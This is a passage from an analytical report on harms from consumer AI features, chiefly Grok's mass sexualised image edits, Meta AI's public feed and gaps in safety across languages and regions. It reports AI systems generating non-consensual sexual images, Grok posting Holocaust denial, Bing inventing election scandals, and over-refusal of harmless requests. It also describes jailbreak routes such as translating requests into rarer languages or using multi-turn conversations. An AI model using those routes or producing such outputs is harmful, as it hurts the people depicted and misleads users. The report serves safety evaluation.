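Several groups estimated the volume of sexualised Grok images from samples of public posts. AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted in eleven days from 29 December. About 65% were sexualised, which implies some 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.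 The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million images in nine days, or 41%.

The Center's estimate works out at about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, and the newspaper's at about 8,300. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cited researchers who had found "well over 6,000" an hour at one point, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The estimates agree fairly well, given that they cover different days and use different definitions.

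The figure for children is much less precise than the total because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of that range as a minimum. The Center also counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so not every image it counted is necessarily illegal. It did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many adults had agreed to the edits.

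Even the lowest of these shares is high. The definition of alignment failure used here excludes deliberate misuse, such as one user making a stranger appear undressed with a photo tool. But if two in five of a feature's images are sexualised, its developer can hardly treat requests for them as an exception to ordinary use.

X first put the responsibility on users. In early January, its safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, a move critics called "monetizing abuse".

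On 14 January X announced a general ban on Grok's account editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and a block by location on generating new pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear. Politis' *'X' Rated* describes restrictions on all users, including subscribers. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* says that the ban on edits applied only where such images are illegal, but only the block on new pictures depended on location. X also said that it had removed sexualised images of children and banned the users who made them.

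In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures, even when told that the people in them had not consented, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). X's main ban had covered Grok's account on X, so some of these pictures may have come from products the ban didn't cover.

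### Official proceedings over Grok

Malaysia had restricted access to Grok nationwide by 12 January 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. That day, the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X. Ofcom welcomed X's new measures three days later but kept the case open to find out "what went wrong". It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom must send X a provisional decision before any final ruling, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

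The European Commission began its own case on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In February, Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into X's handling of Europeans' personal data, including children's (IDPC, *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X*, 2026). The Commission's case was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

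Canada has come closest to a result. In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) concluded a five-month investigation into whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information for deepfakes made with Grok. It found that both companies had broken the country's private-sector privacy law. Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne recommended that they suspend the tool until they had put safeguards in place. xAI accepted only some of his recommendations, and he considered the violation ongoing, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. He cannot fine companies or order them to comply, and his office used the case to ask for both powers.

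People shown in the pictures have also sued. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI in July 2026 after users made sexualised fakes of her, including a video that appeared to show someone drugging her. The fakes followed her public criticism of Grok and its owner, Elon Musk. She wants the court to order xAI to prevent such images permanently, and her lawyers say the case is the first to use privacy law directly against an AI developer. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

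### The Meta AI app's public feed

The Meta AI app harmed some of its users by publishing what they had typed. Meta launched the app in April 2025 with a "Discover" feed, where people could post their exchanges with the chatbot. By June, journalists were finding posts there that hardly anyone would publish on purpose, including medical and legal questions, home addresses, and photos of exam papers with requests for the answers. Some posts led to the person's Instagram profile. One user had asked for help with a character reference for an employee in legal trouble and included the employee's full name, so the feed also exposed someone who had never used the app.

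Posts appeared in the feed only after a user tapped a share button and confirmed on a preview screen, and Meta had said at launch that people were in control of what they shared. But in many apps a share button leads to a choice of friends or saves a link, and the preview did not make clear that everyone could see the post. Some people may have been joking or may not have cared who saw their posts, but that is hard to believe of someone who posted a home address with a legal problem.

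In mid-June Meta added a warning, shown before users posted, that prompts were "public and visible to everyone" and that people should avoid sharing sensitive information. Around the same time, text conversations seemed to disappear from the feed, leaving mostly pictures. Users could make all their earlier posts private with one setting, but this helped only those who realised they had published something.

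### Faults of model, rule and default

When a feature harms people in these ways, the cause may be a model that doesn't follow its rules, rules that don't cover the harm, or a default setting that most people would not have chosen. Each cause needs a different fix.

OpenAI required people to opt in before others could use their voice or likeness in its video app Sora 2, but in October 2025 some videos showed the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. In a joint statement with Cranston and SAG-AFTRA, carried by SAMDB, the company expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

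| Case | Fault | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | Model | Videos broke OpenAI's existing opt-in rule |
| Grok on X | Rule | X banned the edits of adults only after they had spread |
| Muse Image | Default | Pictures followed Meta's policy, and Meta removed the function |
| Meta AI feed | Default | Sharing made a post public to everyone, and Meta added a warning |

Grok is the hardest case to assign. Asato's lawyers say that its instructions forbade helping with crimes but also stated that there were no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. If they are right, many of the edits of adults broke no clear instruction. Vergnolle adds that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. X already banned sexualised images of children, however, so in those cases the model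 and its filters failed to enforce an existing rule.

The feed fits its category less neatly than Muse Image does, because users pressed the share button themselves. But the fault was that "share" meant "share with everyone" unless the user knew otherwise. The chatbot's answers were not the problem, so a better model would not have kept a home address private.

Developers can measure a model fault with the usual failure rate, the share of outputs that break the rules. For Muse Image, that rate would have been close to zero if every picture complied with Meta's policy. For Grok, it would have missed any edit that the rules allowed. More testing against the same rules would not have helped in either case, just as it would not have helped with the internal guidelines that let Meta's chatbots flirt with children.

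### The case for creative use

Meta's aims were fairly reasonable. People enjoy putting friends into birthday cards and holiday pictures, and typing a username is easier than finding and uploading a photo. Meta said its safeguards blocked violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. It could also argue that people with public accounts have already accepted that strangers will see and copy their photos, and that few would bother to turn on an optional feature.

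Musk called British moves against Grok "any excuse for censorship". His objection raises a serious concern about satire, because a rule requiring everyone's consent could let politicians and other powerful people block legitimate mockery.

A person who posts a photo publicly has agreed to let others look at it, but not to let them make a new picture of her doing something she never did. Most of the uses Meta suggested would still be possible under an opt-in system. Someone designing a party invitation, for example, can ask the guests. Opt-in would mainly prevent pictures of people who don't know the user or who would say no, and they have the strongest reason to object. Companies could make a separate exception for political satire without making every public account available by default.

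User controls are also worth having, but they need sensible defaults. If Meta had left the two settings off by default, they would have given people the control it said it wanted to offer.

### Tests with the people depicted

In a consent check, a company asks people what they would choose before it sets a default for them. Meta could have described the planned setting to 200 people with public accounts and asked whether they would want it on. If 60% said no, the true share would probably lie between 53% and 67%, which is precise enough to reject turning the setting on by default. The sample should include likely targets of abuse, such as women with large followings, since their objections may not show up in an average.

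People can agree to something they have misunderstood, so testers need to check their understanding separately. For the Discover feed, testers could have asked people, just after they pressed "share", who would be able to see the post. If one user in ten wrongly thought it was private, a trial with 30 people would have had a 96% chance of including at least one such user.

Trials of the pictures should include both the person who makes each picture and the person shown in it. In a made-up trial with 500 pictures of adult volunteers, users like 475 and the people shown accept 300. Asking only users would give a satisfaction rate of 95%, although the people shown found 40% of the pictures unacceptable. Volunteers will probably be more relaxed than the public, so the share of unacceptable pictures could be higher in real use.

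Before launch, a company also needs to estimate how much abuse is likely. If people request *N* pictures a day, a share *a* of the requests are abusive, and a share *m* of those get past the safeguards, the expected number of abusive pictures a day is *Nam*. With 10 million requests a day, one abusive request in 1,000, and safeguards that miss 10% of abusive requests, the feature would produce 1,000 abusive pictures a day. The company can estimate *a* first from complaints about similar tools, and then from requests in a small staged release.

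The number of complaints about the new feature is a poor measure of abuse if nobody tells the people depicted that the pictures exist. If 2% of them find out and half of those complain, 1,000 abusive pictures produce ten complaints. Notifying people would reduce the harm and make the complaint figures more useful.

Forecasts of abuse are imprecise, but even a very rough one would have shown that people would misuse Grok on a large scale. In the period The New York Times studied, Grok's account posted nearly 490,000 images a day, including about 200,000 sexualised images of women. A forecast a hundred times too low would still have predicted 2,000 of these a day. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the Canadian decision as a warning that companies may be accountable for misuse they could have foreseen. Apps that undress people in photos had existed for years before X put an image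 editor under everyone's pictures.

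## Differences between languages and regions

X could have tested Grok's photo editor thoroughly in English and still known little about how the editor would respond to the same requests in Bengali. Testing in Bengali would also have left gaps, because people speak it in both India and Bangladesh, which have different laws and politics.

### Why safeguards weaken outside English

Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests. This training partly carries over to other languages because multilingual models represent similar meanings in similar ways. It carries over less reliably to languages that were rare in the training data, in which the model may not recognise what a request is about.

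More examples in those languages would help, but they are hard to get. Native speakers who can write harmful test prompts are slow and costly to recruit, machine translation leaves out local context, and language models often refuse to translate harmful text, as Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) explain in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They got round the refusals by replacing the harmful words with labelled placeholders, having a model translate the remaining harmless text, and filling in the placeholders in the target language.

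Datasets that list many languages may contain little in any one of them. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets for content in Hausa, Swahili and French. Some material described as the work of native speakers was machine-translated from English. The datasets contained no native-language material in Hausa or Swahili on self-harm or sexual content, two subjects that matter a great deal in apps with teenage users. One project used the same process for both languages, but its Hausa translations fell below its own quality threshold while its Swahili translations passed easily.

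Filters can also miss inflected forms and alternate spellings. A blocklist containing the Turkish word for knife, "bıçak", misses "bıçağı", its form as a definite object, and "bicak", which is how people type it on an English keyboard. When a prompt is short, the system may be unable to identify its language. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and a bilingual user's phone settings don't indicate which meaning she intends.

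AI filters handle word endings better but are still less accurate in some languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as filters on 21,640 samples in English and seven South-East Asian languages. The models averaged five to six points lower in the South-East Asian languages than in English, on a 100-point score that rewards finding harmful items without false alarms. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

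Slang and dialect cause errors even within English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 finding that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The paper also reports a test of five open systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in romanised Hindi (Hindi typed in Latin letters). Two of the three researchers work for a vendor, Tuteliq, but the test used public data.

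### One language in several countries

Someone who tells a chatbot in English that they are thinking of suicide should get the number 988 in the United States and 116 123, the Samaritans' line, in the United Kingdom. Phones in both countries may be set to English, so the app has to send the chatbot the user's country as well as their language.

Copyright law also varies by region. When government AI safety institutes tested models in Cantonese, they wrote the prompts for Hong Kong, but a reviewer in Canada assessed the answers. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone misuse T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

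People in the same country can disagree about what is safe. Tasawong and colleagues found that Thai reviewers disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family is safe. In Thailand it is a crime to insult the royal family but not to criticise it, though some people consider criticism inappropriate. The team introduced a third label, "sensitive", for such cases.

The results also suggest that local subjects are harder for filters than local languages. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 92.6 on general prompts in English and 84.6 on the same prompts in South-East Asian languages. On requests for content that breaks local norms, it scored 46.0 in English and 32.4 in the local languages. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because the second contained fewer clearly harmful items, which tends to lower this score. Even so, a company that had only translated its English tests would have missed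 most of the problem.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, separated the effects of language and setting more directly. They wrote 670 dangerous requests that mention American places or institutions in four versions each, combining English or Korean with a setting in the United States or South Korea. Another 565 requests had no local content and needed only translating. Across 14 models, using Korean instead of English lowered the average harm score by about 10 points out of 100, and moving the setting to South Korea lowered it by about 4.5.

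The researchers had expected models to be less safe in Korean, but found the opposite. Most of the prompts used tricks to get past safeguards, and those tricks may work less well in Korean. When the team cut the requests down to a sentence or two, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe. People typing into an app rarely use elaborate tricks, so the results for plain requests are more relevant to these apps.

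Individual models also responded differently to similar requests depending on the location. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer about obtaining an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request for Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. Lee and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such inconsistencies are.

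### Instagram's translation of Palestinian profiles

In October 2023, Instagram's "See translation" feature inserted the word "terrorists" into translations of some users' profiles. 404 Media reported that one user had written "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God", which Instagram translated as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". Instagram correctly translated the Arabic phrase by itself as "Thank God".

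Meta apologised and said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations". It blamed a bug, according to Arab News' *Instagram issue apology for labeling some Palestinian user-profiles as ‘terrorist’* (2023), but did not describe the bug. Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, suggests in 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box* that the system had learned to connect the words from online text. Modern translation models process many words together, and nothing in the profile corresponds to "terrorists" or "fighting for their freedom".

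A shortage of Arabic data is a less convincing explanation, since *alhamdulillah* is one of the most common phrases in the language. The fault appeared only when the Arabic was next to an English word for a group of people, so testing Arabic sentences on their own would have missed it. Testing the same text with "Palestinian" and then with "Jordanian" would probably have revealed it. WhatsApp's stickers for "Palestine" showed a similar association a month later.

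### Bing's answers about Swiss and German elections

Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave poor answers in 2023 about elections in Switzerland and Germany, two rich countries with well-documented languages. For AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023), academics and local journalists helped write questions that voters might ask before the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. Native speakers then translated the questions. Software using a local voter's browser settings asked the chatbot 867 questions, many of them repeatedly, and collected 5,759 answers between late August and early October.

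Experts from each place coded more than 1,000 of the exchanges, according to AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections*. A third of the answers contained factual errors, such as wrong election dates, candidates from earlier elections and invented scandals. The chatbot often attributed these errors to news outlets that had reported the facts correctly. It evaded questions 40% of the time, including simple ones about who was standing.

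The chatbot did worse in other languages than in English on the same elections, which suggests that the difference was due to language rather than region. But the errors in English must have had another cause, perhaps that fewer web pages cover a Bavarian state election than an American presidential one.

Microsoft promised to address the problems, but a new sample a month later showed little change. AlgorithmWatch then tested chatbots before other German state elections. *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* reports Google's objection that the group had used its developer interface rather than the Gemini app, where election questions were blocked. The objection is fair for conclusions about the app, but the app's block doesn't help people who use other products built on the same model.

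### Gemini, Grok and national governments

In February 2024, a user in India asked Gemini in English whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi had been accused of implementing policies that some experts had characterised as fascist. The user also posted Gemini's answers to similar questions about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, which were much more cautious.

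Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, wrote that the answer broke the country's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics. On 1 March the ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement.

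A tester could have found the difference in treatment by asking the same question about twenty national leaders. More testing in Hindi or Tamil would not have caught it, since the exchange was in English. It is harder to say whether the answer about Modi was itself wrong. The answer reported an accusation that critics had made, and a minister's anger is weak evidence that it served users badly.

Grok's posts led to legal action in Turkey and France in 2025. In July a Turkish court blocked some of them for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others, which is a crime in Turkey. In November Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been built for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X.

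The French answer was false and would have been just as bad in a country where it was legal. The Turkish case is more awkward for a company because many people think the law restricts legitimate criticism. Local reviewers can warn a company about such a law, but its managers have to decide whether to follow it, challenge it or keep the feature out of the country.

### Multilingual tests in 2025 and 2026

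The AI safety institutes' test is the most international so far. Government bodies from Asia, Africa, Europe, North America and Australia tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards, and humans checked the answers.

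The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language was within about 10% to 15% of the English result. Protection against bypass attempts was the weakest category, with about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, answers in English scored lower than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. Both models were old when the report appeared, and most results come from a single run.

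The models did not always answer in the language of the question. One replied entirely in English to half the Cantonese prompts and in Mandarin to another 42%. Its Cantonese results therefore provide little evidence about the safety of Cantonese text.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested newer open models with 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. They also measured how often each model refused harmless requests of the same form.

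| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo was among the safest models in English but did worst after translation, so a company that looked only at the English results would overestimate its safety in other languages. Llama did worst in English and was much safer in other languages. The refusal figures are probably too high, because human experts agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless.

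Some models also failed most often in English. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Of the 61 model configurations they tested, 22 failed most often in English. But they counted a model separately at each setting for randomness or creativity, and 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok. Those 16 gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

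A model can also seem safer than it is because it doesn't understand the question. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of ten African languages, warns that a garbled answer can pass for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for this and found that incomprehension accounted for only 2.2% of its safe answers overall, too few to explain the difference. Incomprehension may account for more of the safe answers from weaker models in less common languages.

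Safety judgements can also be inconsistent across languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, gave models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety judgements agreed for only 12.8% of the prompts. The inconsistency may be less severe than this figure suggests. If the figure counts only prompts with the same judgement in all 12 languages, and each language independently matches the usual judgement 84% of the time, all 12 would match for about 12% of prompts (0.84¹²). That would still mean an error in about one language out of six, which is far too many for an app.

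### Whether the gap has narrowed

The strongest models now refuse single harmful requests almost as reliably in less common languages as in widely used ones. In 2023, researchers raised the rate at which GPT-4 complied with unsafe requests from under 1% to 79% by translating the requests into less common languages. Another team found at the time that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in widely used ones.

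Lee and colleagues repeated the second team's test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in the less common languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the others (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), a difference that could be due to chance. For models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the gap between the two groups of languages was half a percentage point or less. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points worse in the less common languages, Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points worse, and the small Llama 3.1-8B was 17.4 points worse.

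*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared the safety of 14 models in July, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores both in English and across all four languages tested. The other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English. The sample sizes suggest that English made up a quarter of the combined set, so the combined scores understate the gap between English and the other three languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it would have averaged about 0.49 in the other three.

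Smaller models matter because a company may choose one to keep down the cost of a feature used a billion times. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. By the rule of three, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce one this large.

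Long conversations are still a weakness. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which single translated requests mostly failed to get past current commercial models, but multi-turn conversations in less common languages drew harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time. They suspect that companies fixed the fault that was easiest to measure. Nearly all these tests use deliberately harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about whether a sticker maker will draw something offensive when a person types an innocent word in Yoruba.

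### A pooled rate that hides half the failures

Suppose 95% of a feature's uses are in one language, where it fails 0.05% of the time, and the other 5% are in a second language, where it fails 1% of the time. The pooled failure rate is 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0975%. If the company's limit is 0.1%, the feature passes, even though its failure rate in the second language is ten times the limit.

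| | Larger language | Smaller language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Failure rate | 0.05% | 1% | 0.0975% |
| Failures a day at a billion uses | 475,000 | 500,000 | 975,000 |
| Share of 10,000 tests, if they follow traffic | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Failures expected in those tests | 4.75 | 5 | 9.75 |

The smaller language has 51% of the failures, although the larger one has 19 times as many uses. Halving the failure rate in the smaller language would prevent 250,000 failures a day, slightly more than halving it in the larger one would.

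If the company divides its tests in proportion to traffic, it will see about five failures in 500 tests of the smaller language. Five failures are consistent with a true rate between about 0.3% and 2.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1% after a repair, the company needs about 3,000 tests without a failure in that language. If it still divided its tests by traffic, it would have to run 60,000 in total to get that many.

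The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate the company wants to rule out, not on the number of speakers. A company that sets the same limit for every language therefore needs the same minimum number of tests for each. Even if it cared only about the pooled rate, it should give the smaller language more than its traffic share of the tests. The estimate is most precise when tests are divided in proportion to *w*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *w* is a language's share of traffic and *p* its failure rate. Here that gives the smaller language about 19% of the tests.

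The same reasoning applies to countries. If one country has 5% of the English traffic and its own laws and politics, a test quota for English as a whole will mostly cover other countries.

### Why the reviewers should be local

A quota is useful only if somebody can recognise a failure. In the institutes' exercise, an AI judge and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. As with the detector for signs of psychosis, mistakes could outnumber the real cases. At a 1% failure rate, 3,000 tests contain about 30 failures, but a judge that is wrong 15% of the time makes about 450 mistakes. Its error rate should be lower on ordinary, easier prompts, but it would have to be far lower to avoid this problem.

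The judge missed details that a Farsi speaker noticed. When asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, one model's English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and reporting the gun-making, while its Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour directly. The judge accepted both answers. It also reached different verdicts on two versions of a story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition. The man was called Caleb in one version and Perto, an Afghan name, in the other.

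In late 2024, more than 350 local testers in nine countries tried to get stereotypes out of four language models in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, says in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* that the testers looked for bias in everyday use rather than in elaborate attacks. This makes the exercise unusually relevant to consumer apps. Singapore Law Watch reported that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay.

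The second exercise, in January 2026, tested whole applications instead of models. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make them leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports, only in general terms, that the apps were far more secure in English than in South-East Asian languages they had supposedly been trained for. Volunteers choose what to try, so neither exercise measures failure rates. They are useful because a person in Manila or Jakarta will think of prompts that an engineer in California would not.

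### Meta AI's late arrival in Europe

Companies often release a feature country by country so they can deal with one set of laws, languages and support staff at a time. Meta AI appeared in the United States in September 2023 but did not reach the European Union until March 2025. In June 2024, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, Meta paused its plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product.

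The version of Meta AI that launched in Europe in March 2025 was a text chatbot in six languages. It could not make or edit pictures, and Meta said it had not trained the model on European users' data. Meta began using European adults' public posts for training two months later.

The delay spared Europeans some of the early faults, including the image tool's inability to draw mixed-race couples. But the dispute was about data protection, not safety in French or German, and the 18-month delay is not evidence that Meta used the time for language tests. A company could also meet every legal requirement in a country and still release a feature that nobody has tested in that country's second or third language.

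### The cost of waiting for smaller languages

A serious objection to testing each language separately is that speakers of smaller languages already get new software late, and this could make them wait longer. They may also have the most to gain from a tool that explains an official letter or summarises a foreign web page. Some will use the English version in the meantime, or type in their own language anyway, without the protection that testing was meant to provide.

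The wait need not be long, though. Lee and colleagues' translators took 30 to 60 minutes to adapt each locally specific request, including a harmless counterpart and a marking scheme. At that speed, 150 prompts would take 75 to 150 hours. Generating 20 outputs per prompt would give 3,000 outputs. If three reviewers each spent ten seconds on every output, they would need 25 hours in total. Adaptation and review together would take one person about a month per language, and teams can work on many languages at once. This review would catch many of the obvious faults, but it would not rule out faults in prompts outside the 150.

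Regional work can also produce better safeguards. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a filter designed for South-East Asian cultures, reports differences of less than one point between the region's languages for its largest model.

The break-even rule for AI summaries applies here too. At a failure rate of 1%, a feature is worth withholding only if a failure does more than 99 times as much harm as a successful use does good. A sticker of a hand with six fingers does far less harm than that, so speakers of the smaller language would be better off having the sticker maker now, even with a failure rate 20 times higher. Advice that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts easily exceeds the threshold. A company can therefore test for the most serious failures in every language before launch and measure the minor ones afterwards, or leave out the riskiest function at first, as Meta did with pictures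 in Europe.

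## Review before launch, staged release and withdrawal

A company that measures minor faults only after launch has to notice them when they occur and be able to withdraw the feature. Large companies therefore tend to release features in steps, and their staff can find different faults at each step.

| Step | Uses, in a made-up example | Faults it can find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
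| Risk review | None | Rules and default settings that people would object to | Behaviour that nobody predicted |
| Red-teaming | 10,000 | Serious faults that testers think to look for | Faults in subjects and languages the testers don't know |
| Staff trial | 200,000 a day | Faults common enough to annoy people | Faults that mainly affect children or strangers |
| 1% of users | 10 million a day | Fairly rare faults in ordinary use | Faults that users like or cannot see |
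| Wider stages | Up to a billion a day | Very rare faults, and those tied to a place or a news event | Faults that users like or cannot see |
| Monitoring | All uses the company can read | Changes in faults it already measures | New kinds of fault |

In this example of a staff trial, 10,000 employees each use the feature 20 times a day. A fault that occurs once in 67,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing on the first day. In a similar trial, Google employees found that Smart Reply was suggesting "I love you" as a reply. But a staff trial can miss faults that affect children or Hausa speakers, because employees are adults and may include nobody who types in Hausa.

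A rollback can help confirm a cause, because if complaints stop afterwards, they probably came from the update. It prevents new failures but doesn't undo earlier ones, such as the pictures people had already made with Muse Image's Instagram function.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, human reviewers at Meta had to approve a product change before it could reach billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes the company's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team now fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default.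 According to the documents, Meta was considering automating even reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

Current and former employees objected. One former executive told NPR that launching more things faster, with less scrutiny, meant "you're creating higher risks". Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. It judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

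Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" and that humans were still in control, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sherman described a system that applies rules written by people, such as rules on deleting data, and sends anything the rules don't cover to a person.

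The two accounts agree on most of the mechanics, including the questionnaire and the instant decision. Sherman counts the result as a human decision because people wrote the rule, while the critics worry that nobody has looked at the particular project. Written rules work well for familiar risks but badly for a feature like Muse Image's Instagram function. A questionnaire might have asked whether the feature excluded children and whether adults could opt out, and the team could truthfully have answered yes to both.

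Audits of the automated decisions may catch few wrongly cleared projects. If the system clears 900 projects a year, two of them wrongly, auditors who re-examine a random 5% have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the two. They would do better to concentrate on projects that involve children or new uses of AI.

Human reviewers can also miss errors. Snap's staff repeated a risk rating in four versions of My AI's assessment, and the company called that rating a mistake. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work but that people need to check the systems.

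### Test results from a chatbot Meta did not launch

In June 2025 Meta recorded red-teaming results for an unreleased AI chatbot. The chatbot failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% on sexual and violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm. These figures became public in early 2026 at a trial in New Mexico. Meta said the test results were the reason it did not launch the product.

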